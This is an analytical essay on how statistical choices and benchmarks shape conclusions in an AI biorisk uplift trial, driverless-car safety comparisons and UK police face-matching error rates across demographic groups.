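An earlier trial shows how much a conclusion can depend on the statistical standard of proof. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports on 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They answered written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers.

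On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said none of the differences was statistically significant. It judged significance using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons, because making more comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. OpenAI looked at two groups, five tasks and five measures. If those count as 50 independent comparisons, a useless tool would have a 92% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Dividing by 50 lowers the cut-off to 0.1%, which makes false positives rare but also makes a real effect much harder to detect with 25 people per group.

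OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its report that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, without the correction. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the critics' main objection was that the correction determined whether the chatbot counted as a potential aid to people seeking to create biological threats.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was a mistake because it belongs in studies that test many unrelated ideas, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model made people more accurate. He added that on all five tasks, more experts reached OpenAI's level of concern with GPT-4 than without it, and that the chance of five coin flips all landing heads is 1 in 32. The level of concern was a score of 8 out of 10, which on one task 4 of 25 experts reached with GPT-4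 and 1 of 25 reached without it.

Marcus is right that a single question chosen in advance needs no correction, but his other two arguments are weaker. The same experts did all five tasks, so the tasks are not independent like coin flips. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain stronger biologists, it could lead on every task. The result of 4 against 1 can be described as a fourfold increase or a 12-point one, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time.

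OpenAI reported several measures without naming one as primary, so it is hard to say afterwards which test should have counted. Marcus called for a larger trial with a single preregistered test. Hong and colleagues registered a main measure in advance, but it was so difficult that hardly anyone met it. Their best result, for growing cells among regular attenders, had a *P* of 0.025. It would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks they tested as secondary outcomes, which would require a value below 0.0125.

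OpenAI acknowledged the value choice behind the statistics, writing that standard methods guard mainly against false positives, but that a false negative about a dangerous model may do far more harm. By the reasoning about inductive risk, if missing a dangerous uplift is nine times as harmful as adding needless safeguards, then adding safeguards has the lower expected harm once the probability of a dangerous uplift exceeds 10%. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helps at all on a typical task at about 86%. The 10% threshold applies to the probability that it helps dangerously, and somebody still has to decide how much help is dangerous.

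### Whose uplift should trigger safeguards

Safety policies have concentrated on novices. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, one way a model can count as high-risk for both Anthropic and OpenAI is by being able to help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues explain that scarce expertise has been one of the main historical barriers to such weapons, and that AI could help more people get past it. Nearly 90% of the AI users in their study gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

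Marcus drew the opposite lesson from OpenAI's trial. He was more worried about experts, because few of the students reached the level of concern even with GPT-4, and experts start closer to success. He thought a single malicious expert who got "over the hump" could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

In OpenAI's study, experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as students, which seems to support him, but the gap is weak evidence about who benefits more from the same model. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. The experts worked only on paper, and neither 2026 study gave experts AI, so none of these trials measured how much AI helps an expert in a laboratory.

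Whether novices or experts account for more of the added risk depends partly on how many of each would attempt an attack. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The increase is five times as large for an expert, so novices account for most of the added successes only if more than five of them try for every expert who does. How many of each would try is a factual question, but the evidence is thin because such attacks are rare. The harm from each success may also differ, if experts could make something more dangerous.

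Part of the disagreement is about values, because safeguards also burden legitimate users. A filter that blocks basic instructions hardly affects working virologists, but one that blocks expert troubleshooting could slow down vaccine research. SecureBio proposes that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most likely to cause mass harm, while legitimate researchers keep access under extra oversight. Under that policy, a high score on an expert-level test is enough reason to restrict some help, even before a trial has shown that novices can use it.

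A developer can also use both kinds of evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example in which a model's risk level rises if the model meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is beating the average expert on two or more tests, and another is a novice uplift of at least 30 points. A model that beat every expert but gave novices little help would meet only one of these two. If one condition were enough, that model would reach the higher risk level.

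### What STREAM asks evaluators to disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which kind of attacker each test is about, but does not choose between novices and experts. It also asks which scores would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer set those thresholds before seeing the results. Developers should also report who was in the human comparison group, how much time they had and how they were motivated. Comparing a model with rushed or poorly motivated experts makes it look more dangerous than it is.

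Its 28 criteria cover written tests. For uplift studies it gives only preliminary advice, which includes asking evaluators to define "novice", describe any training in using AI, state whether the models' safeguards were on, and explain how large an effect the study could detect. The definition matters even for the two 2026 studies, because they recruited different groups. Half of the people in the laboratory trial studied or worked in biological fields, while the ten who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues came from outside science. Evaluators who recruit their own company's staff may get participants who are more technically skilled than many attackers.

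*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found large gaps in three developers' reports. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 5 of 19 for the best-documented test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. None of the three developers said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about its model's capabilities.

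## Self-driving cars: the average driver or the careful driver

The biological trials tested small groups of volunteers on staged tasks. Driverless taxis have a much longer record, on public roads, and much of it comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, compared Waymo's record with police data on human drivers. The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that from 2021 to 2024 Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than people driving in the same urban areas.

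| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

(The paper's text gives 3% for Austin. The press release, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%, which is what the unrounded figures yield.)

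We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes on average over that distance, and Waymo had two. The usual 95% interval runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. Averaging the four cities equally would cut Waymo's overall advantage to 45%, largely because Austin's two crashes would get a quarter of the weight.

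### Matching the crashes and the roads

Until mid-2025, American rules made operators of automated cars report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about injuries or about damage above a set amount, often $1,000, and around half of all crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicate reports, incidents off public roads and incidents with a person driving. They then read the description of each remaining crash and, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

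They counted the doubtful cases as reportable. The first and last rows below show what other counts from their data would have given.

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |
| Clearly or possibly police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |

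Counting every Waymo crash would reverse the result, but it would be a mistake rather than a value choice, because police records leave out most of the equivalent minor crashes between human drivers. Whether to include the doubtful cases is a matter of judgement, and including them made the study less favourable to Waymo. At the human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, so the conclusion would change only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

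*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) warns of another mismatch, between counts of crashes and counts of crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, American police reports for 2022 give rates of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles is therefore doing better than human drivers, but would look worse if compared with the 1.9 crashes.

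Roads are harder to match than crashes when comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human figures. The remaining roads still differed, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes the mileage figures needed to adjust for this.

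The comparison also depends on where the city's boundaries are drawn. The IIHS figure for San Francisco covers human driving across the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's own analysis gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo therefore reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS data give about 76% fewer. Waymo still has an advantage under the lower human benchmark, since its own injury rate of 0.67, which includes minor alleged injuries, is about half that figure.

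### Tesla's 43% and the freeway

Tesla's older safety reports compared crash rates without adjusting for the types of road the cars were driven on. The rate for cars using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, was 43% lower than the rate for cars using only Tesla's active safety features. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2021), by the transport researcher Noah Goodall, adjusted for the different shares of freeway driving and found that the rate with Autopilot was 10% lower.

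Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. The following invented figures reproduce both percentages.

| | Crashes per million freeway miles | Crashes per million other miles | Share of miles on freeways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 0.9 | 2.7 | 90% | 1.08 |
| Without Autopilot | 1.0 | 3.0 | 55% | 1.90 |

Autopilot's crash rate is 10% lower on each type of road but 43% lower overall, because a larger share of its miles are on freeways, where crashes are rare. To normalize for road type, an analyst applies the same mix of roads to both rows. If 55% of Autopilot's miles were on freeways, as in the other row, its overall rate would be 1.71, which is 10% below the other row's 1.90.

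After the adjustment, Autopilot still has the lower rate, but by a smaller margin. The adjustment isn't a dispute about values, because anyone who wants to know whether Autopilot makes driving safer has to compare it with driving on similar roads. But it can't remove every difference, since drivers may also switch Autopilot off in bad weather or heavy traffic.

Goodall adjusted separately for age. Tesla owners' ages differ from those of drivers in general, and giving them the general public's age mix would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. That matters for a comparison with the general public, which Goodall could not complete because Tesla did not make clear how severe a crash had to be to count. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the 11% as an increase in crashes with Autopilot on rather than off, which would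 reverse the direction of the gap. Goodall's abstract doesn't present it that way. If the same owners drive with and without Autopilot, the age adjustment raises both rates by the same proportion and leaves the gap between them at 10%.

### Which human driver

The IIHS comparison has no such adjustment for who is driving, so its human average includes people who were drunk, tired, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues say that this compares Waymo with how people actually drive instead of how well they could drive, and they consider both questions legitimate. The average is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's traffic with Waymos would reduce crashes, but a passenger who could get a ride home from a sober, attentive friend needs a different one.

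That benchmark is hard to build, because police record drunk drivers who crash but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk without crashing. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, got round this with a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. They were sober, rested, attentive and cautious for about 18.7% of their driving, but only 12.3% of crashes happened during that time. The crash rate of such a "model driver", relative to the average, is therefore

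12.3 / 18.7 ≈ 0.66,

which Goodall rounds to a 33% reduction. Nearly all of it comes from attention. Attentive drivers had 13.5 crashes per million miles, compared with 20.2 for everyone, while simply being sober lowered the rate to only 20.1. These figures include bumps too minor to cause damage. Alcohol plays a larger part in fatal crashes, so the gap between careful and average drivers is probably wider there.

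Reducing the human crash rates in the IIHS study by a third gives a rough idea of how Waymo compares with careful drivers. Waymo's overall advantage falls from 68% to 53%. In San Francisco it almost disappears, since careful drivers would have 1.60 crashes per million miles and Waymo had 1.56. The overall advantage would disappear only if careful drivers crashed less than a third as often as average drivers.

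Ride-hail drivers are another possible benchmark, and the obvious one for a passenger choosing between Waymo and Uber. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Waymo with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had 14 crashes in just under a million driverless miles, or 14.1 per million. Uber drivers had 15.5 per million in 2020, and two earlier studies of leased ride-hail cars had found rates of 36.2 and 50.5. Waymo's rate is lower than all three, but with only 14 crashes, the difference from Uber could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 50% fewer crashes to 52% more). Waymo also had to report every contact, while Uber drivers may have left some crashes unreported, which would make Waymo look worse by comparison. On the other hand, Waymo did more of its driving at night, when there was less traffic.

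The choice of benchmark does reverse the result for Cruise, a rival company that has since closed its robotaxi service. Its driverless cars had 58.6 crashes per million miles in one programme and 63.9 in another, about four times Uber's rate. But Cruise had publicized a different human benchmark, which combined the two studies of leased cars into a rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles (one per 15,414 miles), slightly worse than either Cruise figure. Chen and Shladover suspect that this benchmark counts some crashes twice. The Uber figure is probably too low, so the true ride-hail rate may lie between the two. The dispute is mainly factual, and better records could settle it.

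Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) also describes the company's own computer model of an attentive driver, called NIEON for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". In simulations of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 62% of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%, according to The Robot Report. Waymo's software therefore had about a third fewer crashes than the model. The model reduced serious-injury risk by 84%, and Waymo's software reduced it by 93%.

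| Human benchmark | What the comparison counts | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the same urban areas | Police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer |
| Careful drivers (rough estimate) | Police-reportable crashes | 53% fewer |
| Drivers of cars from model years 2018–2021 | Insurance claims for injuries | 90% fewer |
| Uber drivers in San Francisco | Reported crashes | 9% fewer |
| Drivers of leased ride-hail cars | Recorded crashes | 61% or 72% fewer |
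| Waymo's attentive model driver | Simulated crashes not prevented | 34% fewer |

Waymo does better in every row, though the rows use different data and only the first comes from an independent study with a large sample. The third row, from a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, addresses the objection that Waymo does better because its cars are newer than most. Waymo's advantage over all vehicles was 92%, so newer cars explain little of it.

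NIEON, in the last row, is a demanding standard because no real person is as consistently attentive. But the model takes over only once a conflict has begun, so it leaves out how a careful driver might have slowed down earlier. Waymo also sets the difficulty of the test. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing the model's parameters makes the test stricter or easier, and that Waymo uses a larger value in the response-time formula for conflicts with vehicles than for those with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A larger value presumably means a slower model driver, so Waymo has to do better to pass when a pedestrian is at risk. This is a sensible value choice, but few people who read that Waymo beats an attentive human will know about it. The choice matters in practice because Waymo (2022) used the test to help decide when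 its cars were ready to drive without a person at the wheel.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law compares self-driving cars with careful drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer with those vehicles than without them. If careful drivers crash 33% less often than the average driver, a car that crashes 20% less often than average could meet the second aim but fail the first, though it would pass if the law named the average driver instead.

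The principles are not yet in force. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) says the government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve it.

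The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. The current draft keeps "competent and careful", partly because a stricter rule could go beyond planned international regulations and delay the benefits of safer cars.

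The tenth draft principle is the most specific about the reference population. It says that any comparison with people should use data that sufficiently represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The IIHS comparison would not meet that condition even if its data were British. The consultation paper cites Waymo's results against average drivers as evidence that automated cars can beat the average, but it treats the model-driver test as possibly closer to the legal standard.

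The draft sets no numerical target. The government argues that early fleets will be too small to show a statistically significant difference, and that crash data arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. It would instead judge behaviour, such as how a car anticipates hazards, and assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as they are. That assumption needs checking against crash data later, because a car could drive well in every test and still have a rare but serious fault.

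A numerical target would also have to specify which crashes count. Goodall cites a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, China, whose authors concluded that the risk becomes "tolerable" when self-driving cars are 75–80% safer than human drivers. Waymo's 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes would miss that mark. The 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports up to June 2026 would meet it, as would its 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death. (The survey asked about deaths, for which Waymo says it has too few miles to draw conclusions.)

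### Lives saved overall, and who bears the risk

The case for a lower standard rests on the number of lives at stake. Scanlon and colleagues report 42,939 deaths on American roads in 2021. If self-driving cars were 10% safer than average and did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 430 deaths a year, and those deaths would still happen in each year spent waiting for a better system. Koopman and Widen trace the idea of deploying at 10% better to a 2017 report from RAND, an American research institute. Waymo also cites RAND's modelling, in which deploying a slightly better system early could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one.

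A 10% improvement would be very hard to verify. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. Measuring a rate like that to within 10% requires data on roughly 400 deaths, or nearly 30 billion miles of driving, about 100 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had travelled by June 2026. Anyone who approved a car on this basis would be relying on less serious crashes and on predictions. Deploying too early could also lead to more deaths later. According to Teoh and colleagues, two crashes, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

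Another objection, which would apply even if the 10% were certain, is that total deaths can fall while the result for one group gets worse. Goodall imagines a self-driving car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but Goodall thinks it may still be unacceptable. Koopman and Widen give a starker case, in which total deaths fall by half but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

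Someone who judges the car by total deaths can reply that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so a person who didn't know which they would be on a given day should prefer the car that saves 900 lives overall. This argument works best if everyone walks and rides in similar proportions. But children and people who can't afford a car walk more, and they would take on extra risk so that others could travel more safely. More crash data could help measure how much risk shifts to them, but couldn't settle whether saving 1,000 lives in one group justifies losing 100 in another.

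Official rules have started to limit such transfers of risk. Koopman and Widen report that a German ethics commission required in 2017 that automated cars reduce harm overall. A European Commission report went further in 2020, recommending that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls. Goodall's imaginary car would meet the German requirement but not the European recommendation. Under Britain's sixth draft principle, self-driving cars should improve safety for all while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which seems to allow a small increase.

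Some critics think that any human driver is the wrong comparison. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues for public transport instead, and points to harms that crash counts leave out, such as Waymos blocking emergency vehicles. By Goodall's figures, car occupants die at about 19 times the rate of bus occupants per passenger mile. For deaths of people outside the vehicle, the ranking depends on whether the rate is per vehicle mile or per passenger mile. Buses are involved in 1.6 such deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and cars in 0.8. But if the bus carries ten people and the car two, the bus has the lower rate per 100 million passenger miles, at 0.16 against 0.4.

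Streetsblog also reports that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Crashes per mile don't capture that extra traffic. The extra driving is unlikely to cancel the safety benefit when a Waymo replaces another car. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, the Waymo could drive more than five times as far before injuries rose. A Waymo trip that replaces a bus ride is harder to defend on safety grounds.

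One result in the IIHS data might suggest that Waymo has moved risk onto others. Its rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers. But this rests on three crashes where about 2.5 were expected, and the interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. Over 271 million miles, Waymo now reports 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 predicted by its human benchmark, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with 93. Those figures are good evidence that Waymo hasn't shifted risk onto cyclists or pedestrians as a whole. They don't separate children or disabled people from other pedestrians, so they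 could miss an increase in risk for either group.

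## Police face searches: the match threshold and error rates by group

Testers have published error rates by ethnicity, sex and age for the face-matching software that British police use. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, can search for that face on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people they had detained. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

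The software scores each photograph in the database for its similarity to the suspect's face and returns the best matches that score above a face-match threshold. If the suspect is in the database but scores too low, the search misses them. If somebody else scores high enough, the search returns a false match, and the police may investigate an innocent person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more suspects.

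The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software, which Cognitec makes. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), it photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets and mixed their photographs with about 180,000 real custody photographs to make a test database. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs it had left out. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 91.9% of the people who were in the database and returned no false matches. At 0.70, it found 99.8% of them but returned a false match in 32.6% of the searches for people who weren't in the database.

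### Police chiefs raise the threshold, then lower it

The Home Office commissioned this testing in the winter of 2023. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, used police documents to trace how police responded. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now of little use, and the next month the council reversed the change.

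Wilding and Boffey describe the stricter setting as a "more accurate version" of the system. It wrongly matched fewer innocent people but would also have missed more suspects. The share of searches that returned somebody fell from 56% to 14%, but this doesn't show which effect was larger because the share includes both right and wrong matches. Two very different sets of invented figures can both produce the same fall.

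| Per 1,000 searches | Clear pictures, few suspects on the database | Poor pictures, many suspects on the database |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect is on the database | 150 | 500 |
| Old setting: right person returned | 150 | 450 |
| Old setting: only wrong people returned | 410 | 110 |
| Stricter setting: right person returned | 140 | 140 |
| Stricter setting: only wrong people returned | 0 | 0 |

The stricter threshold misses 10 more suspects and prevents 410 false results when the pictures are clear, but it misses 310 more suspects and prevents 110 false results when they are poor. As in the argument from inductive risk, the better setting depends on how bad each error is. Someone who thinks missing a suspect is ten times as bad as a false result should raise the threshold for clear pictures and keep it unchanged for poor ones.

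The laboratory's results look more like the clear-picture column, since the software still found 91.9% of people at 0.90. But the volunteers' photographs were generally good, and the right person would probably score lower in a blurred security-camera image. Police could test this by repeating searches from solved cases at both settings. The forces' complaint shows that they had fewer leads, but not how many of the lost leads were useful.

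### What "over 99%" leaves out

Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, which reproduces government statements. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it that October, and the Home Office published it on 4 December 2025. The Home Office summary reported that, at the setting police use, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches where the right person was on the database, but that "in a limited set of circumstances" it was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. The summary did not name the setting or give error rates for any group.

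The full report gives both for a range of thresholds. The false match rates below are for searches in which the volunteer was not on the database.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False matches: white | False matches: Asian | False matches: Black | Black rate divided by white rate | Black rate minus white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0 points |
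| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | – | 0.6 points |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | about 140 | 5.5 points |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 9.9 | 21.3 points |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 4.4 | 39.4 points |

At a match threshold of 0.80, for every 1,000 searches with no true match in the database, the software returned a false match in 0.4 searches for white volunteers, 40 for Asian volunteers and 55 for Black volunteers. The 99% figure does not reflect these errors because it covers only searches for people who were in the database.

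The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But if "over 99%" comes from this test, the table shows that the threshold was about 0.80 or lower, where the false match rates for the three groups were far apart. Police must also have been using some threshold in 2024, because only 56% of searches returned candidates, and without a threshold every search would have.

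The 5.5% false match rate for Black volunteers at the 0.80 threshold is an average of very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). The rate for Black women was about 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women.

A higher threshold changes which group has the worst results. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 13% of Black volunteers, 9% of white ones and 2% of Asian ones. It missed Black men most often, at 17%, although they had few false matches at 0.80. A higher threshold also changes who is harmed. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match harms somebody whose photograph is on the database. A missed match does not harm the suspect, but it may leave a crime unsolved and a victim without justice.

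### Ratios, differences and the people searched for

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the ratio of the Black false match rate to the white rate from about 140 to 4.4, but increases the difference between the rates from 5.5 percentage points to 39.4. An official could therefore say that lowering the threshold reduces bias if bias is measured by the ratio, or increases it if bias is measured by the difference. As with uplift in the biological trials, the difference gives the number of extra cases. Per 1,000 searches of each group, there are 55 more false matches for Black people than for white people at 0.80, and 394 more at 0.70.

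The ratio at 0.80 is also very uncertain. White volunteers account for roughly 1,600 searches, and 0.04% of 1,600 is less than one false match. The standard error of the 0.04% figure, a measure of its uncertainty, is as large as the figure itself, as happens when all the errors come from one person. The white rate therefore probably depends on a single false match. A second one would have roughly halved the ratio but barely changed the 5.5-point difference.

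The ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. At 0.80, 94.5% of the searches for absent Black volunteers correctly returned nobody, compared with 99.96% for white volunteers. Someone could truthfully describe this as "5% fewer correct results".

Another choice is whether to give every group equal weight. The laboratory calculated each group's share of the top wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. If police searched equally often for men and women of each ethnicity, Black women would make up 37% of these candidates and white men 4%. If searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, Black women would make up 9% and white men 29%.

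This reverses which of the two groups accounts for more wrong candidates, but it doesn't make the software fair. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests and white men for 69%. Black women would therefore appear among the wrong candidates about nine times as often as their share of arrests would suggest, and white men less than half as often. The count by arrests helps estimate how many people police will wrongly list, but the rate per search is more useful for judging whether the software makes more mistakes about some people than others.

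The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can affect who is wrongly listed as a possible match more than the software's bias does. The people wrongly listed mostly belong to the same group as the person in the picture. Black people made up about 10% of arrests but 4% of the population, so even software with equal error rates would wrongly list them disproportionately often for their share of the population.

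None of these percentages applies directly to the real database, which is about 100 times as large as the test database. More photographs mean more chances for a stranger to look like the suspect. Computer Weekly reported that in a test of different software, made by NEC, a list of 1,000 faces produced one false match in 60,000 and a list of 10,000 produced one in 6,000. The test database also held equal numbers of white, Asian and Black people. If the real one resembles the arrest figures, about four-fifths of its photographs show white people. That would probably raise the false match rate most for white suspects and make the ratio smaller than in the test.

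### When a difference is "not significant"

The laboratory treats a system as equitable if it finds no difference between groups, if the difference isn't statistically significant, or if the difference has no real consequences for people. It uses the conventional cut-off for significance, a *P* below 0.05.

Accepting any difference that isn't significant makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. At 0.80, the false match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, with standard errors of 0.9 and 0.5 points. The test divides the difference by its combined standard error:

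*z* = (3.8 − 1.5) / √(0.9² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.2.

This difference is significant (*P* = 0.025) because *z* is beyond about 1.96. With half as many volunteers and the same error rates, both standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large and *z* would be 1.6, so the software would have met the laboratory's standard on sex.

The number of searches can make the sample seem larger than it was. The 3,914 searches used photographs of only 401 people, 60 of them Black women, and a person who resembles someone in the database in one photograph will probably do so in others. At a threshold of 0.85, the software returned false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women who were not in the database and in none of those for white women. The laboratory considered the differences at this threshold too small to call significant.

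The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the proposed replacement software at different match thresholds. The software made no errors at one threshold. At a lower one, the false match rate was 6.6% for Black volunteers, 6.3% for Asian volunteers and 3.5% for white volunteers. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (*P* = 0.088).

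The published standard errors give a 95% interval of about zero to 6.4 percentage points for the gap between the Black and white rates, so the rates might be almost equal or the Black rate might be far higher. If the laboratory had tested twice as many people and found the same percentages, the differences would have been clearly significant, with *P* around 0.01.

To show that two groups receive equal treatment, an evaluator must decide how large a gap is acceptable and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If the acceptable gap were one point, this setting would fail, because the data are consistent with a gap of six points. How large a gap to accept is a value choice. An evaluator who treats every non-significant gap as equality makes that choice without saying so, and the groups with the higher measured error rates bear the risk that the test was too small. Equal false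 match rates are also only one definition of fairness and can conflict with others, as the dispute over the COMPAS risk score shows.

### The 2023 test of NEC's software

The police had already relied on statistical significance in 2023, when the laboratory tested NEC software for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reported no demographic variation for searches of stored images. It also reported that live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, showed no statistically significant difference between groups at some settings.

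One of those settings was the default threshold of 0.6. ID Tech Wire reported that the software recognised Black women less often at that setting, but the difference was not significant and was no larger than the effect of changes in the environment. There was one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64. At 0.58 and below, there was a significant imbalance that disadvantaged Black people. So NEC's software could also pass or fail depending on the threshold, but unlike the Cognitec software, it had a publicly known setting at which police could say it had passed.

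The test was too small to show whether false match rates differ between groups, although ID Tech Wire took the absence of false matches at a threshold of 0.64 to mean that the possibility of bias had disappeared. At 0.6, the software's false match rate with a 10,000-face watchlist was about one in 6,000. If one group's true rate was one in 6,000 and another's was twice as high, a test would need about 140,000 independent searches for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The laboratory built its dataset for the NEC test from the same 401 volunteers. The result is still reassuring about the size of the problem, since doubling such a low rate adds only one false match per 6,000 people.

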